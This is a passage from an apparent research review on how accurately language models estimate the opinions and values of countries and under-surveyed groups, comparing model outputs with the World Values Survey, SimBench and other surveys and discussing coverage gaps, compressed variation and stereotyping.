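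Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, extended the comparison to 66 countries and regions, each with more than 1,000 respondents. From the 259 questions of the World Values Survey, they kept the 144 that ask for opinions and had eight models write out percentages for the answers. They scored each model as 1 minus the scaled Wasserstein distance between its percentages and the survey's. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1's scores ranged from 0.897 for the United States to 0.786 for Egypt.

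The researchers found that the average answer of all countries would have scored higher than DeepSeek-R1 for most countries, even though the model's scores look high. That average is the estimator from the previous section that gives every group the overall mean. The 66-country test did not name the country, though, so the model could not use what it knew about each one. A smaller test, of ten countries, did name them. GPT-5's score for China rose from 0.835 to 0.895 when the prompt told it to answer as a Chinese person.

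SimBench, the benchmark of Hu and colleagues, names the population in its prompts and has a score that corrects for ignorant answers:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{TVD(P, Q)}{TVD(P, U)}\right)$$

U gives every option an equal share, so a score of 0 means no better than an equal split and 100 means a perfect match. By this formula, all three answers in the table above score 0. In practice, the benchmark divides by the average distance for the whole data set, because the formula doesn't work when people are evenly divided.

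The benchmark combines 20 data sets with participants from more than 130 countries. The data sets include opinion surveys, personality tests, moral dilemmas and choices between lotteries. One part of the benchmark has 7,167 questions about broad populations, such as the users of a website or the people of one country. The other has 6,343 questions about narrower groups, such as people of a given age or religion, and draws on five large surveys. One of these is Afrobarometer, which interviews 1,200 to 2,400 people in each of 39 African countries about democracy, government and the economy.

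The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. On average it placed 19% of the answers on the wrong options, compared with 35% for a guess that gives every option an equal share. Ten models scored below 0. Scores rose with model size and, across eight models, correlated at 0.94 with results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. All 45 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably do better. Size alone may not be enough, since Hu and colleagues also found that training models to follow instructions makes their predictions worse on questions where people are divided.

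For a low-data group, the average over all these tasks is only a rough guide to how well models estimate its values. Models did comparatively well on ordinary opinion survey questions and badly on jokes and conspiracy beliefs, and estimating what patients want is much more like answering the survey questions. The questions about narrower groups are also unrepresentative, because the researchers picked the ones on which groups differ most.

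### How much the method decides

Surveys usually offer fixed options, but users mostly see a model's values in free text. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, asked five models to answer ten World Values Survey questions as a 52-year-old married man from Berlin, Dhaka or New York. As the man from Berlin, GPT-4o rated the importance of God at 6 out of 10. When the researchers reversed the scale, it answered 8, which corresponds to 3 on the original scale.

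Free answers sometimes matched the survey better and sometimes worse. With English prompts, Llama 3.3's score for the United States rose from 47% with fixed options to 76% with free answers. GPT-4o's score for Bangladesh fell from 85% to 62%. With only ten questions, a few changed answers can cause swings this large, and using GPT-4o to sort the free answers into survey options adds some error. The order of options seems to matter less when there are more questions. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the options of their 144 questions, the countries' new scores correlated with the original ones at 0.966 or higher for every model. This suggests that the same countries tend to score high even when individual answers change.

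Libovický found much larger effects from the way a model generates its answers. Four small open models answered 143 questions, either with a bare number or after step-by-step reasoning. The software either always took the most probable next token or sampled with some randomness. The study measured the squared difference between the model's average answer and the population's, on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, Americans differ from Britons by 0.009 and Germans from Iranians by 0.069. When the model Mistral reasoned step by step, it differed from Americans by 0.022 with sampling, about as much as one Western country differs from another, and by 0.188 without sampling, well over twice the gap between Germans and Iranians.

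In Libovický's study, step-by-step reasoning brought three of the four sampled models closer to Americans and moved the fourth further away. In SimBench it made almost no difference. GPT-4.1's score went from 34.6 to 33.1 and DeepSeek-V3's from 32.9 to 33.2. The two results may be compatible. Libovický built each distribution from many separate answers, and a fresh chain of reasoning for each answer can make them more varied. In SimBench, the model writes the whole distribution at once, so variation in its reasoning adds less.

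It is also unclear whether prompting a model in a group's own language brings its answers closer to the group's. Durmus and colleagues translated questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, but the answers did not move closest to those of people in the matching countries. Liu and colleagues found that using the local language improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons. They tested more languages and newer models, and they used percentages the models wrote instead of token probabilities, so it is hard to know which change explains the different result.

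A model can also match every average answer and still misrepresent people by missing how their answers are related. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society is more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, both across people in the survey and across repeated runs of the model, and then measured the distance between the two tables of correlations. Between pairs of countries, this distance ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Between Mistral and the survey respondents, it was 1.62, even in the setup that had produced the closest average answers. The model's answers were also more strongly correlated with each other than people's were.

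A model has to estimate the values of many low-data groups by combining traits, for example "rural, devout and under 30". If it has the links between traits and answers wrong, it can misjudge each such group even when it is right about the country as a whole. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models against the World Values Survey in 63 countries and a long-running American survey. The models reproduced the overall distributions of answers reasonably well but treated people's demographic traits as much stronger predictors of their answers than they are.

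Chen and colleagues also compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same traits. On the World Values Survey, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table at predicting individuals' answers. The table is hard to beat because it uses survey answers from the same population, so it can't be built for a group nobody has surveyed. For such a group, the fair comparison is with a pooled estimate from other groups. A model could be less accurate than the lookup table on every surveyed population and still be the best source on an unsurveyed one.

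### Who is missing

The most visible gaps are whole countries. *The Culture Within* (2026) examined how models represent 75 countries, but the World Values Survey's seventh wave had data for only 43 of them. Poland was not in that wave, so *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* used Slovak respondents as the closest available substitute. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) dropped Northern Ireland because it had too few respondents.

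Combining surveys increases the number of countries covered. According to *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025), the World Values Survey and its European counterpart together cover 92 countries. SimBench covers more, but very unevenly. Of the 12,352 test questions it assigns to a country, 2,664 concern the United States, while Mongolia, Belarus and Tajikistan have one each. Its list of countries omits Sri Lanka, where the clinic in the first section is located, as well as Afghanistan and Haiti.

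Surveys also miss people inside the countries they cover. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) uses the European Social Survey, which covers people aged 15 and over in private households. That excludes anyone who lives in a prison, in a care home or on the street. The World Values Survey translates its questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of a country's population speaks as a first language. Speakers of smaller languages may have to answer in a second language, and those who speak only their own may not be able to answer at all. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) describes the World Values Survey's results as a country's mainstream views rather than all of its views.

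A national survey can include too few members of a small minority to test a model's picture of them. *ACE-Align* (2026) lists 1,692 World Values Survey respondents for India. A minority that makes up 0.5% of Indians has about seven million members, but a sample of 1,692 would contain about eight of them. If the minority is evenly split on a yes/no question, the share of yes answers among eight randomly chosen members would differ from the true share by about 14 percentage points on average, so a model that estimated the true share perfectly would still appear to be wrong by that much.

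SimBench avoids such noise by requiring at least 300 respondents per group in its large surveys. This sensible rule excludes most minorities. In a country with 1,200 Afrobarometer interviews, an ethnic group that lives only there would need to make up a quarter of the sample to qualify. For the same reason, the benchmark has no groups defined by more than one trait, such as young rural women. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that biases often appear at such intersections.

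Stateless and Indigenous peoples face a further obstacle because most benchmarks sort people by country. A people who live across several states, such as the Kurds or the Sámi, contribute a few respondents to each national sample, and no comparison groups them together. GlobalOpinionQA and the 66-country study report results only by country. SimBench also uses other traits, which vary by survey and include ethnic group for Afrobarometer. For Latinobarómetro, with 19,205 interviews in 18 Latin American countries, the traits include religion, income and city size but not ethnicity. SimBench therefore cannot use that survey to test a model's picture of Indigenous people, though some are presumably among the respondents.

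Surveys can also leave out relevant questions. The World Values Survey has 290 questions for all participants, plus modules used only in certain countries or regions, and some countries omit a few of the common questions. Studies that compare many countries keep to the shared core, so they leave out topics that matter mostly in one region. The core has sections on trust, religion, migration and corruption but none on medical care, so even with a Sri Lankan sample, the clinic could not have learned whom to inform about a diagnosis.

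Age is also a limit, since the oldest answers in the seventh wave are now nine years old. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) treats this as a problem for the whole field, because no newer survey is as comprehensive. If opinion has shifted since then, a model that matches current opinion will look wrong.

### Surveys that reach further

Regional surveys fill some of these gaps. Afrobarometer covers small and seldom-studied countries such as Eswatini, Lesotho and São Tomé and Príncipe, and it records ethnicity. Its questions are mostly about politics and living conditions, so it is a better source on attitudes to government than on family or medicine. Similar surveys cover Asia and the Arab world. Zhou and colleagues warn that these surveys are hard to combine because their questions, sampling and dates differ.

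Some groups are missing from benchmarks even though researchers have surveyed them. Hu and colleagues list the data sets they rejected, usually because of the licence. The list includes the Asian Barometer, the Demographic and Health Surveys and a survey of children. Whoever holds such data could still test a model on it privately. This is probably the cheapest way to widen the evidence, since the interviews are already done.

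For minorities, the most direct remedy is to stop sampling in proportion to population. The 1995 American study of attitudes to cancer diagnosis interviewed as many Korean Americans as European Americans. A general sample would have included far too few Korean Americans to show how divided they were. Studies like this are usually local and limited to one topic, and benchmark builders have made little use of them. But one well-chosen question asked of 200 members of a low-data group can test a model's estimate for that group better than 144 questions asked of eight.

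### Where calibration cannot be checked

Calibration and coverage compare a model's stated confidence with the truth. If a group has never answered a question, nobody can check whether the model's estimate of the group's answer is accurate or whether its interval is the right width.

A handful of answers is a weak test of a model's picture of a group. Suppose a model estimates that 30% of a group agree, with an interval from 25% to 35%, when the real share is 50%. If we asked eight random members, the most likely result would be a four-to-four split. But if the real share were 35%, at the edge of the model's interval, four or more of the eight would still agree 29% of the time, so the result would barely count against the model. With 100 respondents, a result of 50% or more would happen only about once in a thousand times if the real share were 35%. Asking the same eight people many questions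 helps less than it seems to, because each person's answers are correlated. If the eight are unusually devout, their answers will be misleading on every question related to religion.

The best available substitute for testing models on unsurveyed groups is to test them on surveyed groups with little text, and see how accuracy and confidence change as text gets scarcer. If a model's intervals become too narrow as this happens, they are probably too narrow for unsurveyed groups as well. Good results would be weaker evidence about unsurveyed groups, because they would come from populations that interviewers could reach, in languages that had a translated questionnaire, and on questions that survey researchers thought worth asking everywhere.

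## Are models less accurate about groups with little data?

Models are less accurate about these groups by most measures, although it is less clear that the lack of data is the reason. Companies rarely reveal what text they train their models on, so researchers can't count how much of it is about, say, Rwanda. Instead, they use stand-ins such as national income, internet access or a language's share of the world's websites. But countries that score low on these measures may also differ from those that score high in what their people value and in how reliable their surveys are.

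### From rare facts to values

The idea that models do worse where text is scarce comes from research on factual questions. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. People who could look at the relevant page did best on the questions with few documents, which suggests those questions were not simply harder. To test whether the documents were the cause, the researchers trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents.

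The number of documents predicted accuracy only when it counted those that mentioned both the subject and the answer. When fewer than five documents mentioned the two together, the number about the subject alone did not predict accuracy. If values work the same way, a model could be trained on many documents about Tamil films and politics without learning what cancer patients in northern Sri Lanka want their doctors to tell them. However, a model can estimate a group's values from data about similar groups, whereas it can't work out a fact such as Dante's birthplace from Petrarch's.

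*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* looked for the same pattern in values in 2024. Two OpenAI models answered 94 World Values Survey questions as citizens of 21 countries, in a language of each country. The logarithm of the number of websites in the language accounted for 72% of the variation in GPT-4-turbo's error rate and 44% of the variation in the newer GPT-4o's. These figures are hard to interpret because an answer counted as wrong if it missed the survey average by at least half of that average. On a ten-point scale, an answer that was off by 1 point was wrong if the average was 2, but it had to be off by 4 points to be wrong if the average was 8. Countries with low averages on many questions would therefore have higher error rates even if the model's answers were equally far off for every country.

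Both studies used old models, but the pattern persists. The 2026 review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* describes a benchmark of everyday cultural knowledge. Models did well on its questions about the United States and much worse on its questions about Ethiopia asked in Amharic.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

The most detailed recent test is about manners. In 2023 and 2024, the Global Study of Everyday Norms asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate it is to do 15 things, such as flirting, arguing or reading a newspaper, in each of ten situations. They rated these 150 scenarios from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* compares the average ratings with estimates from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each prompt,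 the researchers named a society and a scenario and asked for the average rating people there would give. They ran every prompt five times and averaged the answers.

Within the average society, the models' estimates correlate with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87 across the 150 scenarios. Much of that comes from what societies have in common, since laughing is more acceptable at a party than at a funeral almost anywhere. The models are much worse at estimating which societies accept a given scenario more. For a single scenario, the correlation across societies averages only 0.23 to 0.33, or 0.26 to 0.40 after correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers. The estimates also differ too little between societies, with compression ratios of 0.43 to 0.49.

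When the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students specifically and compared its estimates with the students' answers, the correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. They ran this check because most of the respondents were students and none of the samples was nationally representative, so the models might have described the general population correctly even though their estimates didn't match the survey.

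The models understate the real differences between societies, but given their accuracy, they should understate them even more. The ideal compression ratio equals the correlation, so here it would be only 0.23 to 0.33, which is lower than the models' actual ratios.

We can use the ratio c and the correlation r to estimate how much this reduces accuracy. If we set aside errors in a scenario's overall level, the squared error of the estimates is 1 + c² − 2rc times the squared error from giving every society the same average rating. Reducing the estimated differences between societies to the ideal size would lower that multiple to 1 − r².

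| Model | Compression ratio | Correlation across societies | Error compared with one average for all | Error if differences were the ideal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 98% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 98% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 100% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 91% | 89% |

This calculation is rough because it uses averages over 150 scenarios that vary a lot. For GPT-5, for example, the correlation is 0.62 for kissing and 0.07 for talking. In the typical scenario, though, the name of the society gives these models very little information. Even with differences of the ideal size, a model's uncertainty about where a society stands should be 94–97% as large as that of someone who knows only the worldwide average.

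### Is the error larger where there is less data?

The researchers compared each model's error with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy and was available for 85 of the societies. They first removed any tendency of the model to rate all of a society's scenarios too high or too low. For all four models, the remaining error was lower in more developed societies, with correlations from −0.52 to −0.77. Gemini's average error was 0.61 points for Western societies and 0.88 for African ones.

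Other measures in the same study show a smaller gap, or none. Without that adjustment, GPT-5.4 missed by 0.93 points in the West and 0.94 in Africa, because its ratings were too strict by 0.64 points on average, which outweighed its other errors. The study also measures how much of a society's departure from the worldwide average shows up in a model's estimates, where 1 would be all of it. The four models scored 0.18 to 0.29 for Western societies, 0.18 to 0.33 for African ones and 0.26 to 0.44 for Asian ones. By this measure, the models capture what is distinctive about African and Western societies about equally badly. The comparison probably makes the models look somewhat better on Africa, relative to the West, than they are. More developed societies tend to lie closer to the average, so survey noise makes up more of their measured departures and lowers their scores.

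### Local languages and the default profile

English prompts might not elicit knowledge that a model learned in another language, so the researchers repeated the test for 16 societies and 30 scenarios in the language of each local survey. The correlation across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12. The estimates also varied more, closing 22% to 69% of the gap between their variation and the survey's.

More variation between societies reduces a model's error only if the model assigns it to the right ones. Gemini's compression ratio rose from 0.47 to 0.58 and its correlation from 0.30 to 0.43. By the rough formula above, its error fell from 94% to 84% of what a single average would give. Claude's ratio doubled from 0.41 to 0.82, but its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29, so by the same formula its error rose from 97% to 120%. Part of the extra variation may come from language changing how a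 model uses the rating scale. Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide a clean test because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model recovered the differences between the two, in English or in Arabic.

The researchers also prompted the models without naming a society. In three of the models, the resulting ratings were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States. In Claude, they were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. The ratings were not especially close to Americans' actual survey answers, whose averages ranked between 4th and 24th closest out of 90.

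### Climate opinion in 125 countries

Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, tested more countries on a single question. In 2021 and 2022, the Gallup World Poll asked people whether they would give 1% of their household income each month to fight global warming, and how many others in their country they thought would. The models had to predict the average answer to the second question. Since that answer is a belief about other people's willingness, the study is only indirect evidence about a group's own values.

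The two best models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Maverick, were off by an average of 7.6 and 8.1 percentage points when given only the country's name. When the prompt also gave the share of people who said they themselves would pay, both errors fell to 5.4 points. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash relied too heavily on that figure and were less accurate with it than without it. Given all the available inputs, Claude was about as accurate as an ordinary regression on the same data.

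Errors were larger in countries with less internet access and lower income. Depending on the model, internet access accounted for 8–24% of the variation in error and income for 11–27%. Powdthavee and Geiger attribute this to unequal training data, but the prompts for these predictions included a full set of national statistics. When the researchers swapped the names of rich and poor countries and left the statistics in place, the average error changed by less than one point. This suggests that the models made little use of what they had read about each country, so a lack of training data probably doesn't explain most of the pattern. In poorer countries, people's own willingness may be a worse guide to what they expect of others, or the survey answers may be less reliable. Errors from the name-only prompts would be a better test of whether training data matters.

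The four models were already old or small when the researchers queried them between November 2025 and January 2026. GPT-4o mini's training data, for example, ended in October 2023. Current models would probably make smaller errors, but the study doesn't show whether the gap in accuracy between rich and poor countries has narrowed too.

### Groups within countries

Groups within countries should be harder for models to predict accurately than whole countries, because text about a group like "employed, married women over 60 in Peru" is much rarer than text that mentions Peru.

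da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, tested this with up to 687 groups from the World Values Survey, each a combination of country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. The questions were about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. The models ranged from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Their answers were fairly close to each group's on average, with a median score of 0.83 where 1 is perfect. The researchers then checked whether the pairs of groups that were most alike in the survey were also most alike in the model's answers. The median correlation was 0.06. Some models produced as much variation between groups as the survey did, or more, but they gave it to the wrong groups.

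A study of Europe found a similar pattern. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) had two small open models answer 42 questions from the European Social Survey as respondents from 30 countries. When the prompts gave only age, birth year and gender, the models' country averages did not correlate with the real ones (the median correlation was −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the median to 0.52, but adding further facts, such as education, income and politics, brought no consistent improvement. Averaging the real answers from neighbouring countries, without a language model, came closer to the true levels than any version of the prompt. This average is also a hard baseline for models to beat on a low-data group, as long as the group's neighbours have been surveyed.

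The best result for language models comes from the newest ones. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, gave Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 the national result for a question and had them predict the answers of groups defined by traits such as age, sex, education or region. In 382 cases, a group differed from the national result by too much to be survey noise. The models got the direction of these differences right 79–83% of the time, counting an estimate equal to the national result as half right. A statistical model based on how each group usually differed from the national result in earlier surveys scored 77%. Imam had little incentive to flatter the Claude models, because Imam sells a competing product, which matched them on this test.

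These findings are compatible. Imam's models started from the correct national figure and only had to adjust it, whereas the models in the other two studies had to estimate the level themselves. Imam's groups were also broad ones that European pollsters routinely report. A model can learn from any country's polls that older people tend to be more religious, and apply that pattern to countries it knows less about. This does not help it with a small religious community whose views follow no general pattern.

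*People Are Not Just Their Countries*, a Ghent University study, compared the answers ten commercial models gave when the prompt described nobody with those of 50,116 European respondents. The models' answers were closer to those of richer and better-educated respondents and of people in Western European countries. A respondent's country explained about as much of the variation as all 15 social and demographic traits together, and combining the two explained considerably more than either alone. This suggests that a model that falls back on its own answers will be less accurate about poorer and less-educated people, even within one country.

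### Three explanations for the pattern

The easiest explanation to check is that surveys in poorer countries are noisier, which would make even a correct model look worse there. The everyday-norms study estimated each society's noise by splitting its respondents into two halves and comparing their averages. Adjusting for this noise barely changed the link with development, which ranged from −0.52 to −0.77 before the adjustment and from −0.49 to −0.76 after it, so random noise is not the main cause in that study. But the check cannot detect errors that affect both halves equally. Careless answers or an awkward translation would pull all of a society's averages towards the middle of the scale, and the two halves would still agree.

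Models may also be less accurate about less developed societies because those societies have unusual values. The study measured how far each society's ratings were from the average of the others, and how widely its ratings varied between scenarios. Models made larger errors about societies with unusual ratings and about societies that rated the scenarios more alike. The second effect is expected because the models' ratings varied between scenarios 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as respondents' ratings did. After controlling for both properties, the standardized association between development and error shrank to between −0.17 and +0.15, and in two of the four models it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Development and the spread of ratings are closely correlated (0.71), so the analysis cannot fully separate their effects.

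A lack of text may still matter. A model that has read nothing about a society can only give something like the worldwide average, so its error is as large as the society's difference from that average. If missing text causes errors this way, adjusting for how unusual a society is would remove the effect being measured. A better test is to look at unusual societies that have plenty of text about them. Models should make large errors about these societies if unusual values are enough on their own, but not if scarce text is the cause.

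Japan is a possible test case, since about 4.5% of websites are in Japanese, compared with 0.04% in Hindi. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) had three models advise users from ten countries on personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage. Two AI judges scored the advice from 1 (group-oriented) to 5 (individualist), and the study compared the scores with World Values Survey answers. The advice was too individualist by 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, but too group-oriented by 0.43 for Japan. Jeripity Venkata suspects that the models learned an outdated stereotype of Japan. But advice that hardly varied between countries would produce the same errors, because of the ten countries, Nigeria's survey answers were the least individualist and Japan's were the most. With either explanation, plentiful text did not prevent the error. The evidence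 is weak, since the judges agreed only moderately and survey answers are not on the same scale as advice.

The evidence that too little text makes models less accurate is strongest when comparing topics rather than societies. The four models distinguished societies best on behaviour that people consider vulgar, such as kissing and flirting, and worst on ordinary behaviour such as talking. The researchers suggest that people write more openly about how cultures differ on vulgar behaviour, but nobody has yet counted the documents to confirm this.

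The further training that turns a model into a chatbot may also contribute. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, through this training and compared its answers with people's answers to the World Values Survey in twelve countries. Before this training, the model's answers varied 1.22 times as much as people's did. The first stage, which teaches the model to follow instructions, cut this to 0.59 times, and a gap opened between Western and other countries. Both versions were initially trained on the same web text, so scarce web text alone cannot explain that gap. The study used only six test questions, and it measured the spread of opinion, which can shrink without the average answer becoming less accurate.

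Researchers could adapt the retraining experiment of Kandpal and colleagues to tell these explanations apart. They would choose societies with large random-sample surveys and plenty of text, some close to the worldwide average and some far from it. They would then delete the documents about some of these societies, retrain a small model and check whether its estimates get worse. If a lack of text contributes to the gap in accuracy, the deletion should increase the error, mostly for the unusual societies. If unusual values or noisy surveys fully explain the gap, the deletion should change little. New surveys with larger samples in poor countries would then show which of the two is responsible. A version that needs less computing would use an open model with public training text and count the documents that mention both the society and the topic. Running either test before and after instruction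 training would also show how much that stage adds to the gap.

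## What do models put in place of missing knowledge about a group?

An estimator with no data on a group should return the average of comparable groups, with a wide interval. Language models usually return something more specific. Suppose the Sri Lankan clinic's model was trained on almost no text about patients in a district where 55% want to hear their own diagnosis first. Its answer could be wrong in four ways, each with its own test.

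| Substitute | What the model might predict | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| False consensus | All patients in the district want to be told | Compare the spread of the model's answers with the spread in a survey |
| Country stereotype | Every patient follows the custom associated with the country | Change the country name and the personal details separately, and see which of them moves the answers |
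| Exaggerated difference | The district is nearly the opposite of the capital | Compare the gap between groups with the gap in a survey |
| Dominant culture | Patients in the district answer as Americans would | Leave out the group's name, and see whose answers the model's answers resemble |

One answer can combine several of these errors.

### False consensus

A common way to simulate a population is to describe its members to a model one at a time and pool the answers. Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, tested this with descriptions of 2,414 real people from the Turkish part of the World Values Survey. In each of 20 tests, the model chose one of several reactions to a scenario for each of 40 people. On average, 69% of the simulated people chose the most popular option. When Özkan asked the same model for the whole population's distribution at once, it put 36% on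 its top option. Entropy, which measures spread, was 0.77 for the pooled individuals and 1.46 for the whole distribution. In 85% of the tests, pooling raised the top option's share by more than 15 percentage points, which Özkan counted as a collapse.

These figures compare two of the model's own answers, so they don't show which is closer to Turkish opinion. But the comparison needs no survey, so researchers could run it for any low-data group. A check against a past national election shows that pooling can be badly wrong. The largest party won 42.6% of the vote, but the pooled individuals gave it 88.0%.

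Pooling fails this way when the model assigns each person the most likely answer, as the simulator in the first section did when it made a 60/40 group look unanimous. Sampling with more randomness does little to fix this. When Özkan varied the temperature, which controls this randomness, from 0.3 to 1.3, the standard deviation of the simulated answers stayed at about half that of real ones. Longer life stories made the answers even more alike.

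The problem also occurs outside Turkey. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) compared a fine-tuned model with people on outcomes from social-science experiments that the model had not trained on. The model's answers varied less than people's on 92.4% of the outcomes, and the median ratio of the model's standard deviation to people's was 0.49.

Low spread alone doesn't show whether a model has the group's shared view right. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, separate the two with cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology. It starts from the correlation between every pair of respondents' answers. If respondents share one underlying view, a single factor explains much of their agreement. The share it explains is

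$$VE = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_r \lambda_r}$$

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations and λ₁ is the largest. The method also estimates a consensus answer to each question, giving more weight to respondents who are closer to the shared view. Pothugunta and Lalor did this for people and for models in ten countries, five with low ethnic diversity and five with high. They then compared the consensus answers and the strength of the agreement.

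On corruption, the models' consensus matched people's on 80–88% of questions, but the single factor explained 12–23 percentage points more of the variation in answers among models than among people. The models usually had the right view but overstated how widely people share it. On science and technology, the consensus answers matched on only 36–48% of questions, yet the models still agreed with one another 15–20 points more than people did. On happiness, in the less diverse countries, the models agreed about 31 points less than people did, so they do not always overstate consensus.

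The model "respondents" were ten models, each given six prompts. The study therefore shows how far models agree with one another about a country, not how much difference of opinion one model attributes to its people. Its results still give reason not to treat agreement among models as independent confirmation.

### Asking for the whole distribution

If the error comes from picking the most likely answer for each person, the natural remedy is to ask the model what percentage of the group would choose each answer. In Özkan's tests against the Turkish survey, this moved another 7–10 percentage points of the answers onto the right options in three families of models. Chen and colleagues found a larger gain across 63 countries. For the three models that gave usable results, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human answers fell from 0.27–0.38 when the models gave single answers to 0.04–0.05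 when they wrote percentages.

A model can write "55% tell, 45% don't" in one answer, whereas a single choice leaves out the 45%. But in Özkan's tests, the written distributions were too wide. The ratio of the model's standard deviation to the human one, which should be 1, rose from 0.40–0.56 with single choices to 1.26–1.37 with written distributions. Özkan found this excess spread in all three families and treats it as a property of the method.

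A likely cause is that a model unsure of the shares gives every option a substantial percentage, including extreme options that few people choose. Suppose a group divides 50/35/10/5 over four ordered options. A flat 25% for each option gives a ratio of 1.33, which is within the range Özkan found, so a ratio in that range could come from an answer that contains no information about the group. Özkan lowered the ratio to 1.11 by narrowing the distribution while keeping its average, which also slightly improved the match. But nobody can check how much narrowing is right for a group that hasn't been surveyed.

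Even when a model gives an accurate distribution, it may be reproducing published results. When Özkan asked for the distribution of votes in the past election, the model put only about 5% of the votes on the wrong parties, while the survey respondents' own reports of their party were off by almost 10%. But the election result was well known before the model's training ended.

Özkan also tested for recall on survey questions. Predictions tailored to subgroups were less accurate than repeating the national distribution. Changing an irrelevant fact in the prompt moved the average answer by 1.49 points on a ten-point scale, more than the 1.13 points from changing a relevant one, so the model was reacting to almost any change in wording. The model did generalize somewhat, since descriptions built from five of a person's answers predicted ten others better than demographic traits did, by about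 3 points. A model has no well-known poll or election to recall for a low-data group, so a good match on Turkey's national figures is weak evidence of how well the same method would work for such a group.

### The country's stereotype

A model can also produce varied answers that carry almost no information about the people it is simulating. In the European study described in the previous section, where the models relied mostly on the country's name, Wang also checked whether the simulated answers reflected differences between people within a country. In the four main setups, the median correlation between simulated and real answers within a country was at most 0.028. It rose to 0.079 on a set of 22 questions when the prompt named the two ends of the answer scale in words, but a regression on five demographic traits reached 0.210. When Wang ran the simulation twice, 95% of the variation within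 countries came from random differences between runs.

Wang then gave every respondent the wrong country and left the rest of the profile unchanged. On questions with scales that run in the usual direction, the median correlation with the real country averages was 0.56 with the right name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong one, so the model was using the name. But its answers did not simply become those of the named country, probably because the rest of the profile still contained clues to the real one. Wang describes the result as a "country-level assumption" that details about the respondent do not change.

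Some apparent stereotypes come from the model misreading the answer scale. The main model in Wang's study ranked countries backwards on 11 of 42 questions, and 10 of those had scales that run against the direction of the question. Labeling both ends of the scale in words removed most of the problem on a set of questions chosen to test this.

Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, devised a sharper test for groups within a country. They gave eleven open models eight survey answers from a real American, plus the demographic profile of another American chosen at random. The simulated responses should differ between groups defined by the real traits of the people who gave the answers if the models relied on those answers, and between groups defined by the profile in the prompt if they relied on the profile.

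The models' answers followed the label much more closely than the person's real traits. In reality, people with incomes of $100,000 or more are 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000–50,000 to own stocks or similar investments outside a retirement account. In the typical model, the gap was 51 points between people labelled with those incomes and 2 points between people who really had them. Across all questions in the Pew Research Center survey, the models' answers reproduced 36% of the real differences between groups when people were grouped by label, and 12% when they were grouped by real traits. A statistical model trained on the survey also followed the labels, but it reproduced 27% of the differences by real traits, so the eight answers contained information that the language models did not use.

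Reproducing a known difference between groups is therefore weak evidence that a simulation represents the people in them. A model may also associate a group's label with views that its members don't hold. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a comparison in which models prompted with an identity gave answers closer to what outsiders expected of the group than to what its members said.

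### Flattening and caricature

Researchers disagree about whether models make groups too alike (flattening) or too different (caricature). In the American study, Wang and colleagues found that even when models were given each person's correct profile, they typically shrank the differences between groups to about a fifth of their real size. Chen and colleagues found that one of the most capable models they tested made the gap between the highest and lowest groups 2.3 times too large on American data and 2.5 times too large on the World Values Survey.

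The findings conflict partly because the studies counted different differences between groups. Wang and colleagues looked only at pairs of groups that really differ by at least 5 points, so they could not detect differences that the models invented. Chen and colleagues included groups that barely differ, and found that the models invented many differences. In 28% of their cross-country comparisons, the real gap was at most 10 points and the model's was at least 25. Real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government should provide for everyone, while simulated people differed by 74 points.

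The likeliest-answer problem can also cause both errors. If 55% of one group and 45% of another want patients told, a model that gives every member their group's majority answer turns a 10-point difference into 100 points, because the majorities disagree. If the figures are 90% and 60%, the majorities agree, and the same procedure turns a 30-point difference into zero.

To measure stereotyping, Chen and colleagues use the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

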